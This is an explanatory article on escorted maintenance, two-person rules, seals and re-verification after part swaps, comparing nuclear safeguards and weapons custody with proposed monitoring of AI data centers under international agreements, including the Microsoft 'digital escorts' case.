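# Escorted maintenance, two-person rules and re-verification after part swaps in monitored facilities

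## Why a sealed facility has to be opened

Escorted maintenance, the two-person rule and re-verification are procedures for repairing equipment inside a facility that an outside party has sealed and wants to keep trusting. They come from the custody of nuclear weapons and from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons. Researchers have recently proposed similar monitoring for the large data centers that train and run AI systems, so that rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. When equipment fails in any of these places, someone has to break the seal and go in, and each visit is a chance to add, remove or alter something unseen.

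The operator is the company or state that runs the facility and employs or hires its technicians. The verifier is the outside party, such as an international inspectorate or another state, that needs to be convinced that nobody did anything forbidden inside. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly describe a "Prover" that tries to demonstrate compliance and a "Verifier" that examines the evidence. Under some agreements a state has to fill both roles, because it runs its own data centers and also wants to see inside everyone else's.

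When a machine breaks, the operator mostly wants it running again. The operator also has secrets in the building, such as the weights of its models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), its customers' data and perhaps military or intelligence work. The verifier wants evidence, which usually requires more access. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which a state fears that the openness that would demonstrate its compliance will also make it less secure. So even an operator that is complying with the agreement has reasons to limit inspectors' access.

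The verifier cannot assume that the operator is honest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a state that might spend billions of dollars on getting around the monitoring. Their standard is that lying should be hard to do without getting caught. An operator can use a repair log to find out what its technicians did, but for the verifier the log is a statement by the party under suspicion, so it counts for little unless something outside the operator's control backs it up.

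### What a seal shows

A seal is a uniquely marked device that shows whether someone has opened a closure. Like the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle, it does not prevent opening. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used seals in nuclear safeguards for decades. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) treats the seal as one component of a sealing system, along with the containment (the container or other enclosure around the material) and the means of attaching the seal. Inspectors have to examine all three before relying on an intact seal, because someone could have reached the material through a damaged enclosure without breaking the seal.

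They hope to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken chain of evidence that an item is still what it was when the verifier last checked it. The glossary has no separate entry for the phrase, but the entries that use it make its meaning clear. Containment maintains continuity of knowledge by preventing anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected. Surveillance maintains it by collecting information, through either an inspector's observation or recording devices. A sealing system that works preserves knowledge of the "identity and integrity" of the material, meaning that it is the same item and nobody has changed it.

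The appeal of seals and cameras is largely economic, because inspectors cannot be everywhere and measuring nuclear material is slow. As long as inspectors can use a seal and a camera to establish that nothing has changed since the last measurement, that result remains valid and the IAEA has less need to measure again.

An opening is a maintenance visit in which someone unseals a room, rack or machine and works on it. It breaks that chain unless other evidence covers the gap. An opening is not necessarily suspicious. The glossary allows for seals broken by accident or in an emergency, and for seals that a facility may remove after giving agreed notice. It also cautions that an anomaly in the seals or cameras does not necessarily mean that material is missing. Inspectors verify the material itself to find out.

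During a planned repair, even a seal that works perfectly shows the verifier little more than that someone opened the rack, which everyone already knew. The verifier needs other evidence of what happened while the rack was open.

### One repair: replacing a GPU tray

Replacing failed hardware is routine work at a large AI data center, and when the racks are sealed, it means opening one. GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the computing in AI, commonly sit several to a tray, a metal sled that also carries ordinary processors, memory and network ports. The tray is a field-replaceable unit, meaning that a technician can swap it on site. When one GPU starts producing errors, the operator takes the machine out of service, and a technician opens the rack, disconnects the tray, swaps in a spare, reconnects everything and runs a test. The failed tray goes to a storeroom and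 later to a workshop, the manufacturer or a scrap dealer.

Even if the verifier had inspected that rack in the spring and knew every chip, cable and sensor in it, some of that knowledge may now be out of date.

Replacing a tray makes the inventory out of date, because the rack no longer contains the same chips, even though it may contain the same number. A serial number on the new tray helps with bookkeeping, but Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not secure against a determined adversary.

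The new tray may also not match its label. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, and the IAEA lists dummy fuel assemblies among the things a state might leave in place of diverted material. Unlike fuel, a chip can provide attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of its identity and the firmware (built-in software) it is running. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, points out that existing processors and network chips can use attestation to prove to third parties that they are genuine. The proof depends on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would protect that key against a capable state with physical access. A chip's attestation also doesn't show what else is on the tray.

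The old tray is easy to overlook but perhaps should be tracked, because if it holds eight GPUs and one has failed, seven still work. One such tray is not much of a threat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would require monitoring only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s would need about two years, by the paper's calculation, to carry out 10^24 operations, the level above which its draft treaty prohibits training a model. But a hundred "broken" trays with seven working H100s each would supply 700 chips, which could do the same in about 17 days if someone could network them equally efficiently. In nuclear safeguards, a state's removal of small amounts that add up to a significant one is called protracted diversion, and a verifier who considers each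 tray only on its own could miss it.

Connections matter because some proposed rules govern how chips are wired together. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but have only a low-bandwidth link to the outside. The link is fast enough for the text that a finished model produces but too slow for the data that chips must exchange to train a large model together. This limit holds only while the cabling stays as the verifier last saw it, and replacing a tray involves unplugging and replugging cables.

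Finally, the technician has been working within reach of the monitoring equipment. Under a strict IAEA rule for its own instruments, if someone has compromised a component critical to an instrument's security, the agency cannot authenticate the instrument's data or use them as independent evidence for its conclusions. In a data center, doubt about one sensor is therefore in some ways worse than doubt about one tray, because it could extend to everything the sensor records afterwards.

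In nearly every case the technician will have replaced a tray and done nothing wrong, but the verifier cannot tell that visit from the rare bad one by looking at a fresh seal on the door. The verifier needs either good evidence from during the work or re-verification, a new check afterwards to establish what the rack now contains.

### What the proposals for AI agreements provide

Published proposals for verifying AI agreements have a good deal to offer on watching a data center and much less on fixing one.

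Inspections and cameras are the monitoring measures that governments could set up soonest. In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech scheme, states declare the data centers that house AI chips, inspectors visit and check a random sample of the chips, and cameras and perimeter controls then watch the site. The main purpose is to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Repairs complicate this because failed trays leave the site for legitimate reasons. The cameras would keep recording the kind of event they are meant to detect, and someone would have to decide each time whether it was innocent.

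Scher and colleagues would give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, at least at first. They also suggest siting facilities so that a verification team could reach any of them within 12 hours from an international airport. Although that is quick for an inspection, it is a long wait for a technician with a failed machine, so a good deal would depend on whether inspectors live near the site or fly in. Aarne would extend attestation from single devices to a whole data center and combine it with tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access and verifiable controls on who enters. That combination looks well suited to maintenance, since it could link a hardware change to a person and a time. However, Aarne's proposal is a short conference talk and does not discuss repair.

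Tamper-proof server enclosures are less mature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the things that engineers still have to design and manufacture. The paper sets out six largely independent layers of verification, and the enclosures are needed for one of them, which uses sensors to measure quantities such as power use. Another layer taps the network between chips, and a third uses security features built into the chips. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sensors and network taps would also add hardware to the building, which will presumably need repairs of its own.

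How easily a sealed enclosure can be maintained depends largely on what happens when it is opened. Scher and Thiergart discuss a version that would disable or destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. This would strongly deter tampering, but it would also rule out ordinary repairs inside the enclosure unless the design included an authorised way in. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for a more modest standard modelled on the IAEA's, under which tampering leaves evidence but need not be impossible. This makes repair much easier to accommodate, but someone has to examine the evidence and tell an authorised opening from an unauthorised one. Maintenance also depends on how much each seal covers. A seal around a whole hall has to be removed whenever anything inside needs hands-on work. Sealing each server separately means opening only the one being repaired,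 but there are many more seals to look after.

The proposals come closest to a repair rule in their provisions on moving chips. Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires each state to keep a register of its monitored chips and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' locations, the connections between them and, where available, their serial numbers. Before transferring AI chips, a state must give 14 days' notice, wait for approval, and let inspectors observe. Broken or surplus chips still count as working chips until the treaty body has coordinated certification of their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell parts from them without permission.

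This is a sensible way to handle the old tray, because it removes the excuse that a missing chip was broken. It helps less with the rest of the repair. A failed tray that has to go back to the manufacturer would apparently wait two weeks before it could be shipped, since the emergency exception covers safety and security and does not mention lost computing time. Article V leaves unclear whether carrying a spare from the storeroom to a rack in the same building counts as a transfer, and it sets no procedure for the period when the rack is open. A register that a state updates every 90 days could also be almost three months behind on swaps.

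Maintenance is rarely discussed elsewhere. Baker and colleagues do not include it in their six layers or in the selection of open research problems in their summary. Harack and colleagues have sections on human inspectors, hardware and enclosures of different sizes, but none devoted to maintenance. This is understandable in a young field where researchers are still asking whether verification could work at all. The usual plan, which Scher and Thiergart describe for chips, is to locate the chips at some initial point and then make sure they remain monitored. That is simplest when the contents of a building stay in place.

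Better chips might eventually reduce the problem by letting a verifier govern them remotely, with less concern about who opened which rack. Ansari cites an estimate that the more ambitious on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had them. Until then, a verifier would have to rely heavily on physical access, cameras and seals in buildings where technicians need to keep opening equipment. Whether routine servicing can continue without leaving large gaps in what the verifier knows depends on how often technicians have to open racks, and on how much a second person, an escort, a new seal or a fresh check can each establish.

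## The two-person rule

The simplest way to get evidence of what happened during a repair is to have a second person watch. In nuclear weapons custody, this practice has become the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a protected item and each of two qualified people must be able to detect a wrong act by the other. The area where the rule applies is called a no-lone zone.

Chapter 5 of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, amended 2022) contains a detailed public version of the two-person rule. It replaced a shorter Air Force instruction, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), which aimed to "make sure that a lone individual cannot perform" an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a weapon. Since 2020 the aim has been to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act or procedure. This aim is more modest and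 seems more realistic, because two people beside a weapon can't guarantee that neither will do anything wrong, but they can leave few chances for it and make it likely that someone notices.

### What each member has to be able to do

An Air Force team consists of at least two people authorised by their commander. Each must be certified under a personnel reliability program, which screens people for trustworthiness. Each must also have completed training in nuclear surety (the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons), be assigned to the task, know its surety requirements, and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Members must stop anything improper at once and report it. They keep watching until authorised people relieve them or they have secured the weapon.

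Most of the rule's value depends on the second person's ability to recognize a wrong act. Suppose a security guard is watching a technician replace a GPU tray at a data center. The technician plugs a network cable into a port that joins two groups of chips, which an agreement requires the operator to keep separate. To the guard this looks like routine work, though a network engineer with the wiring plan might recognize the violation. The guard's presence may deter the technician from stealing a tray, but it provides almost no check on subtler acts.

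In its 2020 guidance on insider threats, the IAEA recommends that both people have an unobstructed view of each other and of the nuclear material. They should be able to recognise an unauthorised activity, assess it correctly and report it in time for someone to prevent a theft.

Even an expert with a perfect view can confirm only that the technician followed the procedure, not that the part matches its label. A technician installs a tray with an altered chip using the same hand movements as for a good one. This limit is probably more serious in a data center than in a weapons bay.

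### Why opportunity counts as a violation

Under the U.S. Air Force instruction, personnel must report a violation whenever someone was alone in a no-lone zone and could have tampered with or damaged a weapon, weapon system or critical component, even without proof that the person touched anything.

A person can violate the rule merely by standing in the wrong place for a few minutes. If a violation required harm, the Air Force would hear only about tampering it had already found, and undetected tampering is the most dangerous kind. Opportunity is much easier to establish than harm, because it depends on where people were and for how long. Similarly, if a unit stores a critical component improperly and the investigation cannot positively rule out tampering, the Air Force withdraws the component's certification. A verifier would want the same default, so that after any period of unobserved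 access, equipment is no longer presumed untouched until someone shows that it is.

Deciding what counts as an opportunity takes some judgement. When more than two people are in the zone, one of them can go out of sight, for example into a lavatory, as long as that place gives no access to the weapon and the others know where the person is and why. A momentary lapse is also acceptable if nobody had the chance to do anything wrong. Both exceptions fit the definition well. The Air Force also lets a team member go briefly out of sight to do a specific task when constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. This exception seems to be a concession to practicality, since a person working out of sight may well have an opportunity.

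That last exception would be awkward in a data center. If a technician slides out a tray at the front of a rack while a colleague unplugs cables at the back, neither can see the other's hands. Moving a cable to another port takes seconds, so one of them might do it unseen during even a brief lapse. The pair would have to work on one side at a time, or a camera would have to cover the other side.

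Guards who control entry to a no-lone zone must follow the two-person rule themselves, and they cannot form a team with anyone inside. A guard at the door sees who enters and leaves but not what they do inside, so even an operator who is short of staff cannot count that guard as the second person.

Locks can sometimes replace one of the two people. During maintenance at missile launch control points, the Air Force allows a single qualified member to monitor a particular door if all critical components have been removed and two combination locks secure the entrance. No individual may know both combinations. An empty data hall could be secured similarly, with the operator holding one combination and the verifier the other.

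The Air Force does not let two people who hold only interim certification form a team, but it does not bar either of them from working with a fully certified colleague. The restriction is about trust, since both people may be competent. The Air Force apparently accepts some doubt about one member's trustworthiness as long as it does not have the same doubt about the other.

Emergencies are the hardest case for an outside verifier. The Air Force permits a departure from the rule when there is an immediate threat to people's safety or a weapon's security, and it requires a report afterwards. Exercises don't qualify. The exception is right, because nobody should wait for a partner while a colleague is in danger, but even a justified breach leaves a gap in observation. The IAEA warns that an insider might report a fictitious emergency as a distraction, or create a real one to disguise a malicious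 act. If a technician enters a sealed hall alone because of a fire alarm, the operator can reasonably forgive the breach, but the verifier still needs to check what is in the racks.

### Closer watching for more exposed items

The U.S. Department of Energy, which assembles and dismantles American nuclear weapons, varies its two-person rule according to how exposed the explosive is. Its *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026) defines the rule's aim as ensuring that no lone individual has unrestricted access. It again defines access by opportunity, as being close enough to divert, steal, tamper with or damage the device despite the controls around it.

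The basic form of the rule, zone coverage, requires a qualified two-person team in the area whenever no two-person lock system or other approved security system is protecting the device. Both members must be certified as reliable, have authorised access, understand the technical side of the task, and be positioned to detect a wrong act and respond.

The U.S. Department of Energy requires person-to-person coverage for configurations that are particularly vulnerable to mistakes or sabotage, such as a weapon with its conventional high explosive exposed. No one may come within about six feet of the device alone. During work, both team members must stay within that distance, observe every operation and make sure that it is authorised and correct. Someone reads each step of the procedure aloud, the team performs it, and someone then records its completion. One of the two team members may do the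 reading only if both can step away from the device during the reading. Otherwise a third person must read.

Reading aloud gives the watcher something definite to compare with the technician's actions, and makes two experienced people less likely to drift into working from memory. When work pauses, the team can move further away as long as they can directly see anyone approaching. If a physical cover prevents a lone individual from getting immediate access, the team can return to zone coverage.

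A data center could adopt this arrangement with few changes. Closed and sealed racks would need only zone coverage, while an open rack would need two people within reach of it and a written procedure. The expensive two-person coverage would then last only as long as each repair.

### Screening and the chance of collusion

The two-person rule offers little protection if both people are colluding, however capable and well placed they are. Nuclear organisations try to reduce this risk by screening staff. The Mobility Forum's *Safe, Secure, and Reliable* quotes an official manual saying that the American military's program combines initial screening, security investigations and continuous evaluation. The IAEA recommends looking for debts, a desire for revenge, dependence on drugs or alcohol, adherence to a worrying ideology, and anything else that could expose a person to coercion. It also recommends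 repeating the assessment during employment, because people's circumstances change.

Screening helps, but it doesn't catch everyone. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats* describes reliability programs as imperfect and points to cleared soldiers, officials and contractors who went on to commit theft, espionage and mass shootings. In 2014 an insider at the Doel-4 nuclear power plant in Belgium drained the turbine's lubricant, which shut the plant for months. According to Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, investigators then found that another man with clearance for the plant's vital areas had left almost two years earlier to fight for the Islamic State. He had nothing to do with the sabotage, but his clearance cast doubt on the screening.

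Suppose each technician has a 1 in 100 chance of being corruptible even after screening. If two technicians' chances are independent, the probability that both are corruptible is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundredth of the risk from one technician working alone.

Assuming independence is optimistic, though. Technicians on the same shift may become friends, share a grievance or take orders from the same supervisor, and a corrupt one can try to recruit or threaten the other. If a corrupt first member makes the second corrupt with probability 0.3, the probability that both are corrupt is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. This is 30 times the risk under independence, but still about a third of the risk with one person alone.

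Inattention similarly weakens the rule. Suppose that two technicians each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of being corrupt, and that one works while the other watches. An honest watcher misses a wrong act one time in five. A corrupt technician succeeds if the watcher is also corrupt, or is honest but misses the act. The probability of this happening is 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 2 in 1,000, which is roughly 20 times the probability if honest watchers missed nothing. If the watcher cannot recognise the wrong act at all, the probability rises to 1 in 100, the same as with no watcher.

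The same arithmetic helps explain the rule on interim certification. If incomplete screening left a 5% chance that someone was corruptible, two such people would both be corruptible in 25 cases in 10,000, assuming independence. Pairing one of them with a fully screened colleague would cut this to 5 in 10,000.

These probabilities weren't measured, but they suggest where to focus effort. Better screening lowers the chance that the first person is corrupt, and breaking up familiar pairs lowers the chance that the second joins in. The IAEA warns that the rule loses its effect when people become complacent through long friendship or association, and advises managers to rotate teams whenever possible. Telling technicians who their partners are only on the morning of a job would help a bit more, since it would leave little time for one to recruit the other.

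### Whether more people make a site safer

Adding a third or fourth person does not necessarily improve security, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He was writing about the rush to add guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and identified three ways in which extra guards could reduce security.

Adding guards carries three dangers. The first is a common-mode error, a fault that disables every component at once. A second engine helps an aircraft if the first one stops, but each additional engine could also start a fire that destroys the whole plane. Similarly, each new guard is another potential insider. The second danger is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect someone else to do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation takes more risks because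 it feels safer.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn accepted that guards affect one another's performance but showed how much Sagan's curves depended on assumed numbers. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Total performance then rises far above the peak in Sagan's version and never collapses. If each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by only 5%, the force quickly becomes almost perfectly effective as it grows.

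Even with Sagan's pessimistic numbers, two guards do better than one. If their chances of stopping an attack combine independently, one guard succeeds 75% of the time and two succeed 84% of the time, but adding a third lowers the success rate. We can infer little about real technicians from this, but it suggests that an argument against ever larger guard forces is only a weak argument against pairs.

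Bunn also notes that a larger staff may make a two-person rule possible, because a small group cannot spare two people for every critical job. He says Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule. But he agrees that hasty expansion can mean tired staff, shorter training and weaker background checks. This is a concern for data centers, because an operator that suddenly needed two technicians for every repair might have to hire quickly and pair people it knew less about.

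Ghaffarzadegan reports that Apostolakis, in another reply to Sagan, doubted whether an extra guard counts as redundancy, since each guard may not be able to perform the required function. The objection to the security guard watching a cable is the same. Yellman, also in reply, thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tried to settle part of the dispute by simulating a guard force that keeps growing until security seems adequate. In the simulation, insider infiltration could make security worse, and shirking aggravated the problem. Overcompensation did not have this effect by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. The simulation therefore shows that Sagan's mechanisms are coherent but does not measure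 how strong they are at any actual site.

Bunn suggested using exercises to find out. American nuclear plants already use them to test their guard forces against mock attackers. Something similar would be fairly cheap in a data center. A manager could ask a technician to make a deliberate mistake, such as moving a cable to the wrong port, and see whether the partner stops the work. The results would replace the guess of one miss in five with a measured rate, although people who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual.

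### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

The best-known American failure of this kind involved many people and no known saboteur. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles carrying nuclear warheads onto a B-52H bomber. The bomber flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised the warheads were missing from storage.

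The Air Force's investigators found that the crew that collected the missiles from storage did not examine them properly, the crew that towed them to the aircraft did not verify them, and the bomber's radar navigator checked only the side that carried unarmed missiles. The investigators attributed these failures to an erosion of weapons-handling standards at the two bases. A Defense Science Board task force, which reviewed the incident for the Pentagon, described a longer decline in attention to the nuclear mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force decided to put its nuclear bombers and long-range missiles under a new command after this incident and a mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan.

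Requiring one more person at each stage would probably not have helped much, because several groups already had the chance to catch the error, and one proper look at the right missiles would have stopped the flight. People seem to have relied on checks they assumed others had made, which is close to Sagan's idea of shirking. A two-person rule can fail in the same way when the second signature becomes a habit. This is a good argument for the Energy Department's practice of reading out each step and recording its completion before moving to the next.

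### When both people work for the operator

Everything so far has assumed that the organisation running the site wants the rule to work. The Air Force wants to know whether one of its own people has tampered with a weapon, so its commanders can reasonably choose the team, certify its members and receive the reports. The IAEA guidance likewise helps states and operators protect themselves from insiders. In a monitored data center, however, the verifier mainly worries that the operator itself will cheat.

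Suppose an operator tells two technicians to install an undeclared chip while replacing a tray. Both are skilled, both have passed the operator's screening, and each watches the other throughout, so they fully satisfy the two-person rule. Neither sees an unauthorised act, because their employer authorised it. One may even check that the other installed the chip correctly, making the violation more likely to succeed.

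The earlier calculation does not hold here because the same cause can corrupt both people. If the verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that the operator will order a violation, and that its staff will obey, then the chance that both technicians are compromised is at least 5%, which is 500 times the figure for independent technicians. Adding more employees or rotating the teams would not reduce that chance.

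A second employee does add another potential witness. If each technician had an independent 10% chance of reporting such an order to the verifier, two would give a 19% chance that at least one did. This fits proposals for AI agreements that rely partly on whistleblowers and staff interviews. A second witness is a useful supplement, but it depends on protecting people who speak up. When nobody does, the verifier gains no evidence about any particular repair, since a log signed by two employees is still a statement by the operator.

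The U.S. Air Force faces a milder form of this problem at bases in allied countries where it keeps American nuclear weapons. Host-nation personnel can serve on a two-person team if their country has an equivalent reliability program. But in one arrangement, where a host-nation pilot has sole authority to vouch for others, the Air Force requires an American custody agent or custody force member to be in the exclusion area at all times. A verifier dealing with a rival has more reason to keep its own representative present than the United States has with allies whose staff are screened, and that representative would need to know enough about the hardware to recognise a wrong act.

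## Escorts

An escort is a qualified person who accompanies and watches someone not trusted to work in the facility unobserved. Someone the verifier sends to watch the operator's technicians is therefore an escort. The members of a two-person team check each other, whereas an escort checks the technician and nobody relies on the technician to check the escort.

A two-person team also relies on screening, but a verifier can learn little about a rival's technicians that way, so the assurance has to come from what the escort can see and understand.

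The U.S. Air Force allows a person who doesn't qualify for a two-person team, such as a civilian electrician, into a no-lone zone only for a specific task and only with a full two-person team as escort. The escorts must be able to detect a wrong act. A single escort would in effect be alone with the weapon, because the electrician couldn't judge what the escort was doing.

### Guarding equipment and guarding secrets

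The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers maintenance staff in control MA-5 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems. FedRAMP, the U.S. government's program for vetting cloud services, reproduces the current text in *Maintenance*. MA-5 requires an organisation to keep a list of authorised maintenance workers and verify that anyone working without an escort has the required access authorisation. Everyone else needs a supervisor who has that authorisation and the technical competence to supervise the work.

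An addition to the control, MA-5(1), covers workers who lack clearances or are not U.S. citizens. Their escorts must be fully cleared and technically qualified. Before the work starts, the organisation must also wipe all volatile memory and remove or disconnect all non-volatile storage. If it can't do this for a component, it needs another safeguard.

These precautions back each other up, since a visitor whose escort looks away still finds no data to read. However, FedRAMP's Class C baseline, one of its sets of minimum requirements, includes the escort but not the wiping, so a cloud provider that does only the minimum depends on the escort alone.

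According to NIST's notes on MA-5, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, an escort's access authorisation matters for work on or near the system, while their competence matters only for maintenance on the system itself. By that reading, a plumber fixing a pipe above the racks needs an escort with permission to be there, while an engineer updating a server needs one who also understands the update.

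A companion control, MA-2, requires organisations to approve, monitor and record maintenance, and to wipe equipment before sending it elsewhere for repair. After the work, they must check that any security controls it might have affected still function. This check would help a verifier catch a camera that a technician unplugged during a tray swap and forgot to reconnect, but it would miss an altered chip on the new tray, because all the security controls would still be working.

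Escorts in classified American buildings are mostly there to protect information. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) sets the rules for the rooms where intelligence agencies handle some of their most sensitive information. A cleared escort must watch uncleared visitors the whole time and make sure they don't come across anything classified. The room's security officer decides case by case how many escorts a group needs, and briefs each escort beforehand. A light or sign warns staff that an uncleared visitor is present. The facility logs each visitor's name, organisation, citizenship and purpose, and keeps the log for two years.

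The same rules give preference to maintenance staff who already hold the right clearance. They also keep computerised diagnostic equipment under control inside the facility, so that classified data does not leave on a repairer's laptop. In an emergency, fire crews are escorted as much as is practical, and anyone who sees something secret signs a statement about it when feasible.

The escort rules require a clearance and a briefing but do not mention technical skill. That is reasonable for protecting information, because the escort mainly has to know what is secret and keep it out of view. But an escort guarding a machine against sabotage has to understand the repair. A facility can easily hire escorts to protect information and then rely on them to prevent sabotage.

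### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that engineers in China had been helping Microsoft maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held unclassified but highly sensitive data, including material that directly supported military operations. The Pentagon requires people who handle such data to be U.S. citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft has a global workforce, so it arranged for Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, to act as go-betweens.

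A job began when an engineer in China filed a ticket. An escort in the United States picked it up and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly described the task, such as a firewall update or a bug fix, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's system.

This was stricter on paper than escorting a repairer around a building because the engineer never touched the system, but the escort often just transcribed the engineer's instructions. An escort at Insight Global, a Microsoft contractor, said "we really can't tell" whether the engineers' work was malicious. The company's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month. It had advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and technical skills were only preferred.

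Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful, the escorts would have no idea. To judge such a script, an escort would have to open the file, follow the code, and know enough about the servers to tell a repair from a backdoor. Software updates are even harder to judge because they often arrive in a form that people can't easily read. The tasks also varied so widely that escorts had little chance to become expert in any of them.

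Pentagon officials had raised the possibility of Microsoft hiring Americans to maintain the cloud directly. Indy Crowley, who negotiated for Microsoft, told ProPublica that this would have made the move to the cloud too expensive, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance". Escorts saved money largely because they were less skilled than the engineers. An escort who could properly judge the engineers' commands would have been qualified to do much of the work, and would presumably have cost about as much as an engineer.

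Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts were trained to protect data and prevent harm. Insight Global said it assessed candidates' technical abilities. Microsoft also pointed to an internal review of requests, called Lockbox, and to automated code checks. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the idea, added that audit logs could reveal problems and called the remaining risk minimal. These other checks may well have caught things that the escorts missed. Erickson thought the damage an engineer could do was limited, and said escorts were there mainly to stop engineers from seeing passwords and customer data, which leaves open who was protecting the system itself.

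ProPublica found no proof that an escorted engineer had attacked the government, but said it would be hard to know. Chinese officials have broad legal authority to collect data, and a Yale scholar of Chinese law doubted that citizens or companies there could meaningfully resist a direct request from the security services. An honest engineer could therefore still be ordered to cooperate, as an operator's technicians could.

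The Insight Global escort complained repeatedly over several years. Tom Schiller, a former contractor, raised concerns with a Defense Department hotline and with lawmakers in 2024, but the inspector general at the department's IT agency referred the matter to management and closed the case.

In August 2025 ProPublica obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the government that February. The plan described how screened operators would escort unscreened personnel, but it did not mention that the unscreened personnel included foreigners working abroad, or that a staffing company might employ the escorts. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement. Microsoft had also hired and paid Kratos, the outside firm that assessed its compliance. This is normal under FedRAMP, and Kratos strongly denied that the payment affected its judgement. Even so, a verifier should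 probably hire and pay its own escorts, and an agreement should state what those escorts have to know.

### The Pentagon's response

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud work within days of the first story. ProPublica then found a similar arrangement in a Microsoft cloud for other parts of the government, and Microsoft suggested it would do the same there.

In August the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*, Hegseth also required an outside audit of the code that Chinese nationals had submitted, and ordered a separate investigation into whether anyone had harmed the Pentagon's systems. If no competent escort watches the work as it is done, someone may have to review years of it later. In December the Pentagon did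 not respond when ProPublica asked how the audit and investigation were going.

The Pentagon kept using escorts but tightened its rules. Hegseth wrote in July that foreign engineers should never maintain its systems, but in August the department told ProPublica that escorted foreigners might be an acceptable risk, depending partly on their country, if they could only view the systems. In September it barred staff from adversarial countries and required escorts to be technically qualified in the code or system concerned. ProPublica reported that the new rules also require detailed logs of the escort's and escorted person's names, the commands used and any changes to settings.

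NIST had already recommended that people supervising on-site repairs have technical skill. Finding out whether a given escort has that skill is harder than requiring it. The Pentagon could test escorts by planting deliberate mistakes for them to catch, as a manager could with a two-person team. The logs are an improvement because they let an expert review a session that the escort didn't fully understand.

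Congress went further in December 2025, in the annual defense policy law. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on access by citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries of concern, even under American supervision. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) instead describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries, which is a different group. On either reading, Congress barred some people from access even with an escort. It also required the Pentagon to brief its defense committees by June 2026 and then annually for three years.

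An operator is unlikely to let a rival's engineers repair its machines, so the verifier can't do the repairs itself. It has to watch people it would rather exclude, or check their work afterwards.

### Escorts for inspectors

Nuclear inspectors are also escorted, but in their case the host is protecting itself from the visitors. Under standard safeguards agreements, a state may send representatives with IAEA inspectors as long as this does not delay or impede the inspection. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* covers visits under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access beyond routine inspections. U.S. officials or their designees accompany the IAEA team, and both groups show their credentials before entering. The government keeps its right under the protocol to limit access.

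Inspectors need that wider access because escorted visits to declared sites can miss a great deal. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an extensive secret weapons program in Iraq. Annual inspections of its declared facilities had detected almost none of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The model Additional Protocol followed in 1997. But wider access also gave inspectors more chances to see commercial or military secrets unrelated to their work.

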